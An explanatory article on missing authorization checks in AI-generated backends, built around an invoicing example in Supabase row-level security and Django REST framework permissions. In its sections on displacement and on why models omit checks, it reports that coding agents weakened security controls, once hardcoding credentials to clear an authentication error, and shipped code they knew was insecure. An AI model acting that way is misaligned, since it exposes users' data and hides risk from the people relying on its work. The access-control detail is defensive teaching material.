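# Framework defaults and missing authorization checks in AI-generated backends

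## What an authorization check is and what a default can do

The backend of a web application is the part that runs on a server. It receives requests from browsers and phones, reads or changes records in a database, and returns responses. For each kind of request, it has a function, usually called a handler, and a route, the web address that leads to that handler. Coding models, which are language models that write software from plain-language descriptions, now produce whole backends, sometimes for people who will never read the code.

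A backend also has to check who may see or change what. If a handler lacks that check, the application still runs, but a user who changes a number in a web address may get somebody else's data. Security engineers call this kind of fault broken access control. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, has ranked it first among web application risks since 2021, as Yang, Kang and colleagues note in *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026).

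Some frameworks (the libraries on which developers build backends) and some databases refuse every request unless the developer has written a rule that allows it. Forgetting a rule then blocks legitimate users instead of letting unauthorized ones in. Programmers designed these defaults to guard against human forgetfulness, long before coding models existed. Models may omit rules for other reasons, so the same defaults could help model-written code more or less than they help human-written code.

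### Authentication, authorization and the invoicing app

Authentication establishes who is making a request, for instance by checking a password. Authorization decides whether the requester may perform this operation on this data. A request can pass one check without passing the other. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* notes that a logged-in user is often not allowed to do everything the system is technically capable of, and that some resources, such as a login page, should be open to visitors who have not authenticated.

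Take a small invoicing service. Alice and Bob are both customers, and each of them writes invoices there to send to clients of their own. Invoice 17 belongs to Alice. The service has four operations, and the correct answers are these:

| Operation | Anonymous visitor | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| View the public price page | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| List my invoices | Refuse | Allow, showing only Alice's | Allow, showing only Bob's |
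| Read invoice 17 | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Edit invoice 17 | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |

Suppose the service later adds refunds, which only staff may issue. A function-level check enforces that rule using the operation and the requester's role, regardless of which payment is involved. Without this check, an ordinary user who works out the address of an administrative function can call it. *API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization*, a summary of OWASP's category for this fault, gives the example of an address that returns all users.

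Enforcing the rule "only the owner may read invoice 17" requires an object-level check, which establishes that the requester may access this specific invoice, not just invoices in general. Checking login, role, and permission to use the read operation isn't enough, because Alice and Bob could both pass those checks even if only Alice owns the invoice.

Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, use almost exactly this case to explain why such faults are hard to find. Their handler takes an invoice number from the web address, requires a login, and returns the invoice with that number. Any customer can therefore read any invoice. The repair is one more condition in the database query. In simplified form:

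```
find invoice where number = 17
find invoice where number = 17 and owner = the logged-in user
```

Duarte and colleagues observe that the handler with the shorter query would be correct, unchanged, in an application where invoices were shared documents. It is wrong here because in this business invoices have owners, and only owners may read them.

Yang and colleagues, who built a tool that searches source code for missing checks, give a definition strict enough to test code against. Every path through the handler must include a check before the access takes effect. That check must use the authenticated caller's identity, concern the object that the handler actually touches, end the request when it fails, and be strong enough for the operation. If the handler identifies the caller by an account number that the browser sends, Bob can send Alice's. If it confirms that Bob owns invoice 30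 and then returns invoice 17, it has checked the wrong record. If it detects the mismatch but only logs it, the request still goes through. If Alice shared the invoice with Bob only for reading and the handler lets him edit it, the check was too weak for the operation.

An authorization check can come later in a read than in a write. A read takes effect when the data leaves the server, so a handler may fetch invoice 17, compare its owner with the requesting user, and then respond. A write takes effect at the statement that performs it, so the check must come before that statement.

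An authorization check may compare owners, restrict a query to the caller's records, call a permission library, or test that a record's parent belongs to the caller. It may also sit in a different file from the handler, so reading the handler alone will not always settle whether a check is missing. Code that looks like a check may also fail to restrict access. Yang and colleagues found a business-intelligence product whose code called a permission library to determine whether the caller could delete a given access token, and stopped the request if not. But the code built the token description it passed to the library from the caller's own identity, so the library always allowed the deletion. When they asked the language model they were using to look for authorization flaws in that code, it reported none.

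MITRE, which maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, uses the term "missing authorization" only for a product that performs no check when someone tries to reach a resource. Duarte and colleagues treat a missing check and a check that enforces the wrong rule as two forms of the same failure. The distinction hardly matters to Alice, since Bob reads the invoice either way, but it is important for judging defaults, because a default might turn absent checks into wrong ones.

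### Why models leave the check out

A typical request to a coding model might be to build an invoicing app that has a price page and lets customers list, view and edit their invoices. The request covers all four operations but doesn't specify when the app should refuse them. A competent developer would infer this. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited public applications that AI agents had built almost entirely, and traced each vulnerability to the change that introduced it. The most common cause was what they call hidden security rules, which are requirements that safe code must meet but that the user's request does not state. They add that breaking these rules often doesn't visibly change how the application works, so nobody notices.

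In the invoicing app, Alice can log in, see a list, open invoice 17, correct an amount and save it whether or not the object-level check exists. A missing check becomes visible only when someone logs in as Bob and asks for invoice 17. That test has to expect the request to fail, and a list of desired features gives no reason to write it. "List my invoices" is probably the safest of the three private operations. The word "my" hints at the rule, unlike a request to read an invoice by number, and a list with Bob's invoices in it would look wrong to Alice.

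More formal descriptions do not necessarily help. OpenAPI, a widely used format for specifying a web service's operations, has fields for how callers authenticate. *OpenAPI Specification Extended Security Scheme* (2022) points out that it has none for object-level rules. A specification can detail every route of the invoicing app without stating who owns an invoice, unless its author adds that to the free-text descriptions.

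Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, distinguishes a capability failure, where the model could not have written the protection, from a specification failure, where it did not infer that the task required it. To test how much of the problem is specification, Farinha gave models security requirements from a general manual, chosen without seeing the tests, and kept the model the same. The code became more secure on two benchmarks, but its added strictness broke some functional tests, and the share of solutions that were both functional and secure did not improve significantly. Because each experiment used one model and one attempt per task, the results only tentatively support the specification explanation.

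*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) offers similar evidence from a neighbouring field. It had language models simulate network components such as firewalls, and then attacked them. Many attacks succeeded when the models had documentation of what the component should do. Stating the security requirements stopped most of these attacks. Firewalls are very different from invoicing apps, but in both cases a description of what the component must do can leave out what it must refuse.

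Unstated rules cannot be the whole explanation, though. When Deng and colleagues reran the tasks behind some of the vulnerabilities, in some runs the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. The model had the relevant knowledge in those runs, but the task did not require it to act on that knowledge before finishing.

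### Three kinds of default

OWASP's guide points out that an application must either answer or refuse a request, even when no rule applies to it. A default is what the application does in that case, and there are three kinds.

Under default-allow, the backend grants access unless code or configuration refuses it. Under default-deny, the backend refuses access unless code or configuration grants it. Under forced declaration, the program fails to build, start or respond until the developer states an access rule. Suppose the author of the invoicing app writes the four handlers and not a word about access:

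| Default | Price page | The three invoice operations | What the author sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-allow | Open to everyone, correctly | No access rule stops anyone, Bob and strangers included | An app that seems finished |
| Default-deny | Closed to everyone, wrongly | Closed to everyone, Alice included | Refusals or empty pages |
| Forced declaration | Unavailable | Unavailable | An error where the operation should be |

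The case for default-deny rests on the last column. Under default-allow, a forgotten rule produces no error, and the people most likely to discover it are those looking for such gaps. Under default-deny, the same mistake locks Alice out of her own invoices, and somebody will soon complain. OWASP recommends denying by default partly because mistakes in access rules will happen, so developers should not count on having written a rule for every possible request. The 2025 edition of its Top 10, as reproduced by the Secure Controls Framework, lists as a common fault access that should be limited to particular users or roles but is open to anyone.

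However, no default can fill in the correct answers for the invoicing app. Duarte and colleagues write an authorization policy as a relation, permitted(*u*, *r*), which is true when user *u* may act on resource *r*. For reading invoices, the correct relation is true for Alice and invoice 17 and false for Bob and invoice 17. Where the app's author has written nothing, default-allow makes the relation true for every pair and default-deny makes it false for every pair, so neither matches the policy. Forced declaration assigns no value and stops the program until the author declares a policy, but the author can declare that anyone may read any invoice.

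The price page is supposed to be public, so under default-deny it needs an exemption, which is code or configuration that opens an operation the default would have closed. Somebody has to decide that the price page should get one and invoice 17 should not. In many systems the exemption is a single line, and the same line would open the invoice handler if applied there.

Some "deny" defaults refuse anonymous visitors everywhere but admit anyone with an account. With no further rules, such a default correctly refuses anonymous visitors on all three invoice operations but wrongly refuses them the price page. It behaves as default-allow for object-level checks, so Bob can still read and edit invoice 17.

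OWASP's guide recommends explicit configuration even when a framework already denies access by default, because the default may change in a later version without the developer noticing. It also advises developers to decide on the authorization requirements before looking at what a framework offers. A coding model given a framework and a list of features tends to approach the task in the opposite order.

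### Fewer omissions, or the same omissions elsewhere

The first of two hypotheses about model-written backends, the reduction hypothesis, is that protective defaults lower the omission rate, which is the share of operations needing a restriction that lack an effective one. On this view, a missing rule that would otherwise go unnoticed breaks a feature, so the model or its user notices the problem and adds the correct rule when fixing it. A model that knows how to write an ownership check, but left it out because nothing prompted it to write one, would add the check after seeing a request denied.

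The displacement hypothesis is that the missing decision reappears elsewhere, in a permissive policy, an exemption, or the use of a privileged key, which is a credential that bypasses the rules. Here too the model detects the broken feature. But the error message for the refusal doesn't identify the owner of invoice 17, and the quickest way to clear it is to give more people access. Deng and colleagues describe a group of vulnerabilities that arose when an agent weakened a security control to remove a visible error. In one case, an agent got around an authentication error from Supabase, a hosted database service, by adding a login route with fixed credentials written into the code.

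Displacement can also happen when there is no error to clear. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examined what models write when the task is the policy itself. A rule that gave access to "the assigned nurse" became one that gave access to anyone with the role of nurse. The models also frequently dropped conditions about ownership. This is evidence against the idea that stating the rule is enough, since the input did state it. The equivalent in the invoicing app would be a policy that lets any customer read any invoice. A tool that only checks whether a policy exists would find one, but Bob would still get invoice 17.

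Both hypotheses can be partly true. The smallest grant that makes Alice's screen work again is often "any logged-in user", which blocks anonymous visitors but still lets Bob in. A default could therefore reduce the omissions that expose data to anonymous visitors while displacing the object-level ones, and it would look like a clear success in a test that sends only anonymous requests. To tell the two effects apart, a tester has to keep the application and the model fixed, change the default, and request invoice 17 twice, once without logging in and once as Bob.

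## How row-level security works in Postgres and Supabase

Many applications built on Supabase have no handler where a developer could put the authorization check. Supabase hosts databases that run PostgreSQL (Postgres), a widely used open-source database, and generates a web interface for each one, called the Data API. JavaScript in the browser sends requests straight to the Data API, which passes them on to the database. The check that stops Bob from reading invoice 17 therefore has to be inside Postgres, which has two features for controlling access. Grants determine whether a database role can use a table at all, and row-level security (RLS) filters which rows that role may read or write.

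### From the browser to the row

When Alice opens her list of invoices, the app's JavaScript sends two credentials with the request. The first is the project's publishable key (the anon key in older projects), which Supabase intends to be public and which anyone can copy from the app's code. The second is a JWT, a signed token that Alice's browser received when she logged in and that contains her user ID. A visitor who has not logged in sends only the key.

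The Data API turns the request into a query and runs it under a Postgres role. Supabase's current guide, *Row Level Security*, describes three roles: `anon` for requests without a logged-in user, `authenticated` for requests with one, and `service_role` for trusted server code that holds a secret key. Alice's and Bob's requests both run as `authenticated`, so policies distinguish them by calling `auth.uid()`, a Supabase function that returns the ID of the user making the request.

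Postgres checks the grants first. If `authenticated` has no permission to read the invoices table, Postgres returns error 42501, "permission denied", without evaluating the policies. If the grant exists but nobody has enabled RLS on the table, the query returns every row it matches. When RLS is enabled, Postgres also checks each row against the table's policies, which are true-or-false conditions, and returns only the rows that pass.

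| Grant to `authenticated` | RLS | Policies | Alice asks for all invoices | Bob asks for invoice 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | On or off | Any | Error 42501 | Error 42501 |
| Yes | Off | Any (Postgres ignores them) | Every customer's invoices | Invoice 17 |
| Yes | On | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Yes | On | Owner only | Alice's invoices | Nothing |
| Yes | On | Always true | Every customer's invoices | Invoice 17 |

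Without policies, a Postgres table allows access by default when row-level security (RLS) is off and denies it when RLS is on. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the official documentation chapter on this feature, explains that a new table has no policies, so any role with a grant can reach all of its rows. A single statement turns RLS on, after which Postgres allows only the access that a policy permits. Turning RLS off again leaves the policies in place but stops Postgres from applying them, so a codebase can contain a correct ownership policy for invoices while any role with a grant can reach every invoice.

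### The invoicing app in SQL

Here is the invoices table with its grants and policies, in SQL, the language in which developers define and query databases:

```
create table public.invoices (
  id        bigint generated always as identity primary key,
  owner_id  uuid not null references auth.users (id),
  client    text,
  amount    numeric
);

-- Grants: customers may use the table, visitors may not
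revoke all on table public.invoices from anon, authenticated;
grant select, insert, update on table public.invoices to authenticated;

-- Switch row-level security on
alter table public.invoices enable row level security;

-- Policies: which rows
create policy "read own invoices" on public.invoices
  for select to authenticated
  using ( (select auth.uid()) = owner_id );

create policy "create own invoices" on public.invoices
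  for insert to authenticated
  with check ( (select auth.uid()) = owner_id );

create policy "edit own invoices" on public.invoices
  for update to authenticated
  using ( (select auth.uid()) = owner_id )
  with check ( (select auth.uid()) = owner_id );
```

`USING` is a condition on rows that already exist. Postgres applies it as if the developer had added it to every query, so one `select` policy covers both "list my invoices" and "read invoice 17". Bob's request for the list returns his own invoices, and his request for invoice 17 returns an empty result. This meets Yang and colleagues' strict definition of an object-level check because it compares the authenticated caller with the owner of the row the query touches.

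`WITH CHECK` sets a condition that a row must meet after a write. An `insert` has no existing row to examine, so it uses only `WITH CHECK`, which here stops Bob from creating an invoice in Alice's name. An `update` uses both clauses. If the developer leaves `WITH CHECK` out of an update policy, Postgres also applies the `USING` condition to the new row, so the omission is harmless. An update also needs a `select` policy to find its rows. Without one, it changes nothing and reports no error.

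The price page needs its own table, and there an always-true condition is correct:

```
alter table public.prices enable row level security;
revoke all on table public.prices from anon, authenticated;
grant select on table public.prices to anon, authenticated;
create policy "anyone reads prices" on public.prices
  for select to anon, authenticated using ( true );
```

Postgres doesn't refuse all forbidden requests in the same way. With the SQL above, these are the outcomes:

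| Request | What stops it | What the sender receives |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor reads invoice 17 | Missing grant | Error 42501 |
| Bob reads invoice 17 | `USING` | An empty result, no error |
| Bob edits invoice 17 | `USING` | Zero rows changed, no error |
| Bob creates an invoice owned by Alice | `WITH CHECK` | Error 42501 |

The silent refusals matter for the reduction hypothesis, which relies on someone noticing when a rule is missing. If the author turns on RLS but forgets the `select` policy, Alice sees an empty list, just as a customer with no invoices would. The author will notice the mistake only if they expect an invoice to be there. A forgotten `insert` policy is easier to spot because creating an invoice fails with an error.

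Supabase advises developers to write a test file for every table, covering allowed and refused operations for visitors and for logged-in users, including a stranger. Silent refusals complicate these tests too. If the test for Alice editing her invoice checks only that the statement ran without error, it passes even when no rows changed. The guide therefore has the test return the changed row. For Bob's refused edit, the test should check after the attempt that invoice 17 is unchanged.

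### Missing and permissive policies

The simplest failure is a table where RLS was never enabled. If `anon` has a grant on that table, anyone with the publishable key can do whatever the grant permits to every row. In an April post introducing instructions for coding agents, Supabase (2026) reported that agents repeatedly skipped RLS on tables that the Data API exposes. Supabase's own tools could also fail to apply RLS changes to the live database. *Declarative Schemas 2.0 with pg-delta* (Valleteau and Xie, 2026) describes a new version of the tool that compares a project's schema files with its database and writes the script to update it. The new version includes changes to RLS policies, grants and view settings, which the previous version could skip. New projects get it automatically, but existing ones have to opt in.

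The policy `using (true)` admits every row, which is the intention on the price table. On the invoices table, `for select to authenticated using (true)` still keeps visitors out but lets Bob read all of Alice's invoices. A policy that names `anon` opens the table to visitors, and one that names no role applies to every role. Supabase also lets apps create "anonymous users", who have no permanent account but whose requests run as `authenticated`, not `anon`.

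Less obvious conditions have the same effect, even with RLS on. *Supabase RLS policy checker (free, runs in your browser)*, from Abbi Labs, a company that sells security scans, flags policies that only test whether the caller is logged in, such as `auth.uid() is not null`, on tables with an owner column. That condition looks like an authorization check but only establishes authentication. The tool also flags `with check (true)` on inserts, which would let Bob create an invoice under Alice's ID.

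A correct policy can also lose its effect when somebody adds another. Postgres policies are permissive by default, and when several apply to a query, Postgres joins them with OR. Suppose "read own invoices" is in place and a developer adds this for a new support screen:

```
create policy "support reads invoices" on public.invoices
  for select to authenticated using ( true );
```

Every logged-in customer can now read every invoice. The ownership policy is still there, and a reviewer who sees only that policy would approve it. PostgreSQL's documentation shows a legitimate use of the same mechanism, in which one policy lets all users view a table and another lets them change only their own rows. Developers can also declare a policy restrictive, and Postgres then joins it with AND, so it can only narrow access. An extra condition in a handler usually makes the check stricter, but when an agent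 responds to an empty page by adding a permissive policy, access can only widen or stay the same.

Some policies test the right thing but take the answer from the user. Suppose only staff may see refunds, and the policy looks for a staff role in the caller's token:

```
using ( (select auth.jwt()) -> 'user_metadata' ->> 'role' = 'staff' )
```

Supabase lets users edit their own `user_metadata`, so Bob can mark himself as staff. The guide recommends storing such facts in `app_metadata`, which users can't edit. Even then, the token contains an earlier copy of the data, so if the company removes Alice from a team, her token still lists the team until her browser refreshes it.

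RLS filters rows but doesn't distinguish between the columns in them. If a `profiles` table has an `is_admin` column, a policy that lets users update their own row is correct at the row level, but it also lets them set `is_admin` to true. Every policy that checks that column will then give them administrator access. Postgres allows grants on individual columns, which solves this, but the developer has to notice the problem first.

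### Routes around the policies

A view is a saved query that applications can use like a table. Suppose the invoicing app has a view of unpaid invoices. Supabase warns that a view normally runs with the rights of the role that created it, usually `postgres`, and so bypasses the policies on the tables underneath. If Bob has a grant on the view, he can read everyone's unpaid invoices. Since Postgres 15, a developer can prevent this by setting `security_invoker = true` on the view, which makes it apply the caller's policies. In earlier versions, the developer can revoke access to the view or put it in a schema (a named group of tables) that the Data API doesn't expose.

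Nothing in a request for a view indicates that the view needs this setting, so omitting it is a specification failure in Farinha's sense. In a test described in its April post, Supabase asked agents only for a view returning all reports, and counted an answer as correct only if it included `security_invoker`. It compared agents working from training alone, agents with access to Supabase's tools, and agents that had both the tools and new instructions, which include a reminder about views. Across six varied scenarios, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed 58% from training alone, 50% with the tools and 67% with the instructions as well. For OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, the figures were 71%, 71% and 88%. The sample was small, a language model graded the answers, and these percentages measure general task completion, not security. Every model used `security_invoker` correctly when it had the instructions.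 Agents with only the tools could search the documentation but never did.

Functions declared `SECURITY DEFINER` also run with their creator's rights, which is sometimes useful. Suppose Alice wants to share invoice 17 with her accountant, and a table called `invoice_shares` records who may see which invoice. The policy on `invoices` has to query `invoice_shares` to check whether the accountant may read the row. If the policy on `invoice_shares` queries `invoices` to check who owns the invoice, each policy triggers the other, and Postgres stops with an infinite-recursion error. Supabase recommends using a `SECURITY DEFINER` function that reads the shares without triggering their policies.

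That function has to do its own authorization. The guide's version returns only the caller's shares and sits in a schema that the Data API doesn't expose. In an exposed schema, anyone with permission to run the function could call it over the web, and it would run with its creator's privileges. If it took a user ID as an argument, Bob could pass in Alice's. The developer also has to give the function a fixed search path, the list of schemas in which Postgres looks up names. Otherwise a caller may be able to substitute an object of their own. An ordinary feature such as sharing can require code outside the simple owner policy, and that code is easier to get wrong.

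PostgreSQL's documentation also describes a race condition that can affect policies that query other tables. If Alice withdraws the accountant's access and then changes the invoice, a query running at the same time could check the old permission but return the new contents. Locking the permission table prevents this but reduces performance somewhat.

The `service_role` key bypasses RLS. If the key reaches the browser, any visitor can use it to get the app's full access to the data. Developers can easily expose it by accident in Next.js, a popular web framework, which sends every environment variable whose name begins with `NEXT_PUBLIC_` to the browser. Supabase automatically revokes its newer secret keys when it finds them in public GitHub repositories.

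Keeping the service key on the server prevents that leak, but requests made with it still bypass the policies. A server handler that fetches invoice 17 with the key receives it no matter who asked, so the handler needs its own ownership check. The same is true of a server that connects directly to Postgres as the role that owns the tables, because Postgres normally exempts owners too. `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` applies the policies to owners, but roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute stay exempt. If the handlers in such an app lack ownership checks, it can send Bob invoice 17 even with RLS enabled and a correct policy on every table, and inspecting the database alone won't reveal the problem.

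### How Supabase's defaults changed

Supabase originally gave all three roles permission to read, insert, update and delete in every new table in `public`, the standard schema. Postgres leaves RLS off until someone turns it on, so anyone with the project's public key could read and change a new table as soon as it existed. In its changelog entry of 28 April, Supabase (2026) explains that it made the grants automatic to save a step for the person who reviewed each database change and enabled RLS along the way.

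| Date | Default | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Originally | Automatic grants to all three roles, RLS off | Every new table in `public` |
| 2025 | RLS on | New tables made in the dashboard |
| From 30 May 2026, over a few weeks | No automatic grants | New tables in new projects, however made |
| 30 October 2026, as scheduled | No automatic grants | New tables in existing projects, however made |

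The 2025 change came the same year as CVE-2025-48757, a vulnerability report about unprotected databases behind apps built with the AI tool Lovable. In a review of that year's security work, Supabase (2026) lists the change alongside warning labels, email alerts and an automated adviser that looks for misconfigured tables. For tables created outside the dashboard, the company documented an event trigger, code that Postgres runs when somebody creates a table. The trigger can switch on RLS automatically, but the developer has to install it.

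Coding agents generally create tables by sending SQL rather than using a dashboard. Infobae's *Hallan 16 mil bases de datos de Supabase que exponen contraseñas* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the security firm UpGuard pointed out that tables created programmatically, as AI assistants create them, don't get RLS automatically. Supabase's head of information security replied that its projects are secure by default and that customers control how they configure them. These statements can both be true, since the default depended on how somebody created the table. The difference matters in practice because AI agents now create 60% of new Supabase databases, according to Knight (2026) in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*.

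A smaller change in spring 2026 made exposed tables harder to find. The Data API used to give anyone with the anon key a full description of the project's tables and columns. Supabase ended this for new projects on 11 March and for all projects on 8 April. Anyone who can guess an exposed table's name can still read the table.

In an April changelog entry, Supabase wrote that agents, scripts and AI platforms now create tables too, often with no person reviewing the change. It would therefore stop granting access automatically, and whoever creates a table would have to write the grant. The first version of the entry, Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026), set 30 May as the date for all new projects, but the company later amended this to a gradual rollout starting that day. The May step did happen. On 10 June, developers of Supabase's command-line tool changed its local default to match the new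 cloud default, according to the commit message reproduced by Coveralls (2026).

The evidence for the October step is weaker. Firerun's *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026), published ten days before the step was due, still gave the original date. Releasebot's *Supabase Release Notes*, which gathers the company's announcements, has no entry from 9 October to 13 November confirming or postponing the step. Abbi Labs treats it as in force on a page updated on 1 November. The step probably went ahead on schedule, but the Abbi Labs page is third-party evidence, and some existing projects may have switched later than others, as new ones did in the spring.

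### What explicit grants close and what they leave open

Suppose an agent uses SQL to add a `payments` table to the invoicing app without setting any access rules. Under the old default, a stranger with the publishable key could read, alter and delete every payment. Under the new default, the stranger and Alice both get error 42501. Postgres enforces this whether the agent used the SQL editor, a migration script or an AI tool. The new default also affects server code that uses the service key, because `service_role` bypasses policies but still needs a grant.

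Existing tables keep their grants, so an unprotected invoices table from 2025 remains open until somebody revokes its grants or switches RLS on. Supabase says in the changelog entry that existing tables are unaffected, and the SQL it published for switching early changes only the privileges that future tables receive. One line in the entry's timetable could suggest otherwise, because it warns that tables without explicit grants will stop being reachable after 30 October. The change also doesn't extend to custom schemas that a project exposes through the Data API. The published SQL covers only tables and sequences (the counters that generate row numbers), although the corresponding setting in the command-line tool also covers functions.

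RLS itself works as before. A table created by SQL still starts with RLS off unless the project has a trigger to enable it, so the grant is now the only thing keeping strangers out. The error message includes the statement that would remove it. If a visitor's request to read invoices fails for lack of a grant, the accompanying hint contains:

```
GRANT SELECT ON public.invoices TO anon;
```

Supabase presents this hint as a way for agents to correct their own mistakes, but the hint doesn't mention RLS. The role in the hint is the one that made the failed request. An agent that tests a page before building the login would receive the statement for `anon`. If it runs that statement on a table with RLS off, the error disappears and every visitor can read every invoice. An agent that tests as Alice would receive the statement for `authenticated`, which would expose the invoices to Bob but not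 to visitors. As Abbi Labs notes, a policy with a careless condition can also have no effect while a grant is missing. It would then take effect when somebody adds the grant to fix this error.

Following the hint is still less dangerous than the old default, because it grants one operation to one role, while new tables used to grant four operations to all three roles. If an agent ran only the statement above, visitors could read the invoices but not change or delete them. The changelog's instructions for undoing the change restore all four operations for all three roles on every table in `public`. Supabase tells developers to revoke access to private tables individually afterwards.

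The outcome also depends on whether RLS was already on. If the agent created the table in a project with the RLS trigger, running the hint's statement clears the error, but queries return no invoices until somebody writes a policy. Explicit grants and automatic RLS together require two decisions before anyone can read an invoice. With explicit grants alone, one statement is enough, and the hint supplies it to an agent that may be under pressure to clear an error, as in the cases that Deng and colleagues describe. The hint contains only the grant, although Supabase tells developers to treat the grant, enabling RLS and the policies as a unit. Supabase's instructions for agents now include the grants step.

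## How permission classes work in Django REST framework

A typical Django application connects to its database as a single role, which usually owns the tables and so bypasses row-level security. Unlike a request through Supabase's Data API, this connection doesn't identify the customer making the request. The Python code therefore has to include the check that stops Bob from reading invoice 17.

Django is a general web framework for Python, and its handlers are called views. Django REST framework (DRF) is a package that many teams install on top of Django to build web APIs, which return data instead of finished pages. Django and DRF have separate access settings, and neither set covers the other's views.

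DRF controls access with permission classes, which are short pieces of Python that answer yes or no to a request. A project can list some in a setting called `DEFAULT_PERMISSION_CLASSES`, and DRF then applies them to every API view that doesn't have its own list. According to Django REST framework's *Permissions*, the official guide to this feature, a project that leaves the setting out gets `AllowAny`, which admits everyone, logged in or not. The guide that came with version 3.16.1 of Django REST framework gives the same default. To refuse anonymous visitors everywhere, a developer has to add this to the project's settings file:

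```
REST_FRAMEWORK = {
    'DEFAULT_PERMISSION_CLASSES': [
        'rest_framework.permissions.IsAuthenticated',
    ]
}
```

DRF is therefore default-allow as shipped, and becomes default-deny for anonymous visitors only after someone configures it. When a model builds a project from scratch, it also writes the settings file, so it can omit the protective default as well as individual checks. In an existing project, a person may have added the setting years before a model was used.

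An author can build the whole invoice API from a few lines:

```
class InvoiceViewSet(viewsets.ModelViewSet):
    queryset = Invoice.objects.all()
    serializer_class = InvoiceSerializer
```

The queryset is the set of records the view works with. The serializer converts those records to and from JSON, the text format the API uses to exchange data. DRF uses this class to produce operations to list, read, create, edit and delete invoices. The customer's feature list did not include deletion, but under `AllowAny` a stranger can delete every invoice in the system.

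### From request to record

Suppose Bob asks for `/invoices/17/`. DRF handles the request in this order:

1. It authenticates the caller and stores the result as `request.user`, which is either Bob's account or a placeholder for an anonymous visitor.
2. It calls `has_permission` on each class in the view's permission list. This is the view-level check. If any class answers no, DRF returns an error and the body of the view never runs.
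3. The view calls `get_object()`, which looks for invoice 17 in the view's queryset and returns "404 Not Found" if it isn't there.
4. `get_object()` calls `has_object_permission` on each class and passes it the invoice. This is the object-level check.
5. The view returns the invoice or, if Bob sent an edit, saves the change.

The object-level check comes before the save, so an edit meets the timing requirement in Yang and colleagues' definition.

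Most of the classes that DRF supplies, however, never deny a request at step 4. `IsAuthenticated` checks only whether the caller has logged in, and its inherited object-level method always returns `True`. `IsAdminUser`, which admits only staff, inherits the same method. `DjangoModelPermissions` checks the permissions that Django stores for each user, such as "may change invoices". This check is function-level, so a customer who holds the permission can change anybody's invoice.

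Only `DjangoObjectPermissions` includes its own object-level check. It needs an additional component, such as the django-guardian package, to store each user's permissions for each record. By default, it requires permission to create, change or delete a record but not to read one, so Bob could still read invoice 17 even if he could not edit it.

Most developers who want an owner check therefore have to write one, and it is short:

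```
class IsOwner(permissions.BasePermission):
    def has_object_permission(self, request, view, obj):
        return obj.owner == request.user
```

The official guide has a similar example, `IsOwnerOrReadOnly`, which allows every read request before it compares owners. That would suit a blog where anyone may read a post but only its author may edit it. In the invoicing app, it would stop Bob from editing invoice 17 but still let him read it. A model that has seen this example many times could easily reproduce it for private records, and a reviewer skimming the code might miss the problem because the owner comparison is where they expect it.

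### Where the object-level check does not run

Even a correct `IsOwner` class protects only requests that go through `get_object()`. Other requests skip some or all of DRF's checks:

| Request | View-level check | Object-level check | Effect of a filtered queryset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or edit invoice 17 through `get_object()` | Runs | Runs | Bob gets "not found" |
| List invoices | Runs | Does not run | Bob gets only his own |
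| Create an invoice | Runs | Does not run | None |
| An API view looks up invoice 17 itself | Runs | Runs only if the code calls it | None |
| A plain Django view returns invoice 17 | Does not run | Does not run | None |

DRF doesn't run the object-level check on every row of a list because that would be slow. With `IsOwner` in place and the queryset still set to `Invoice.objects.all()`, Bob gets a refusal when he asks for invoice 17 and then finds its contents in the list. The remedy is to replace the fixed queryset with a method that selects the caller's own records:

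```
def get_queryset(self):
    return Invoice.objects.filter(owner=self.request.user)
```

This filter also applies to `get_object()`, which searches the same queryset, so Bob's requests to read or edit invoice 17 fail with a 404. If a model filters the queryset because of the word "my" in "list my invoices", it therefore protects the other two private operations as well, provided it uses one class for all three. If it writes a separate function for each operation, the filter in the list function doesn't protect the others.

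Creation needs its own rule because there is no existing record to check. If the serializer accepts an `owner` field from the browser, Bob can create an invoice in Alice's name. The developer can make that field read-only and have the server fill it in:

```
def perform_create(self, serializer):
    serializer.save(owner=self.request.user)
```

If the `owner` field is writable, Bob can also edit his own invoice 30 to transfer it to Alice, because he passes the object-level check. A `WITH CHECK` condition in Postgres would block this, but DRF tests only the record it fetched, before the edit. A similar gap appears if the app stores invoice lines as separate records. Bob can create a line and set its invoice to 17, and unless the serializer checks who owns that invoice, DRF will add the line to Alice's bill.

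Code that fetches a record directly also avoids the check. Suppose the app gets a button for sending payment reminders, and the API view behind it begins with this line:

```
invoice = Invoice.objects.get(pk=17)
```

(A real view would take the number from the web address.) This uses Django's object-relational mapper (ORM), which turns Python expressions into database queries. It is ordinary, working Django code, but it bypasses both the filtered queryset and `IsOwner`. The developer has to call `self.check_object_permissions(request, invoice)` on the next line or use `get_object()` instead. If they forget, no error appears, and Bob can send reminders to Alice's clients.

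### The invoicing app under three configurations

The first configuration is the short `InvoiceViewSet` class with DRF's shipped default. The second uses the same class and adds the global `IsAuthenticated` setting. In the third, the author keeps that setting and also adds the owner permission, the filtered queryset and the rule for creation:

```
class InvoiceViewSet(viewsets.ModelViewSet):
    serializer_class = InvoiceSerializer   # owner is read-only
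    permission_classes = [IsAuthenticated, IsOwner]

    def get_queryset(self):
        return Invoice.objects.filter(owner=self.request.user)

    def perform_create(self, serializer):
        serializer.save(owner=self.request.user)
```

The table shows who can abuse each of the four operations:

| Operation | `AllowAny` | Global `IsAuthenticated` | `IsAuthenticated`, owner permission and filtered queryset |
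|---|---|---|---|
| View the price page | Nobody (it is public) | Nobody, but visitors can't see it without an exemption | Nobody, but visitors can't see it without an exemption |
| List my invoices | Bob and any visitor get everyone's | Bob gets everyone's | Nobody |
| Read invoice 17 | Bob and any visitor | Bob | Nobody |
| Edit invoice 17 | Bob and any visitor | Bob | Nobody |

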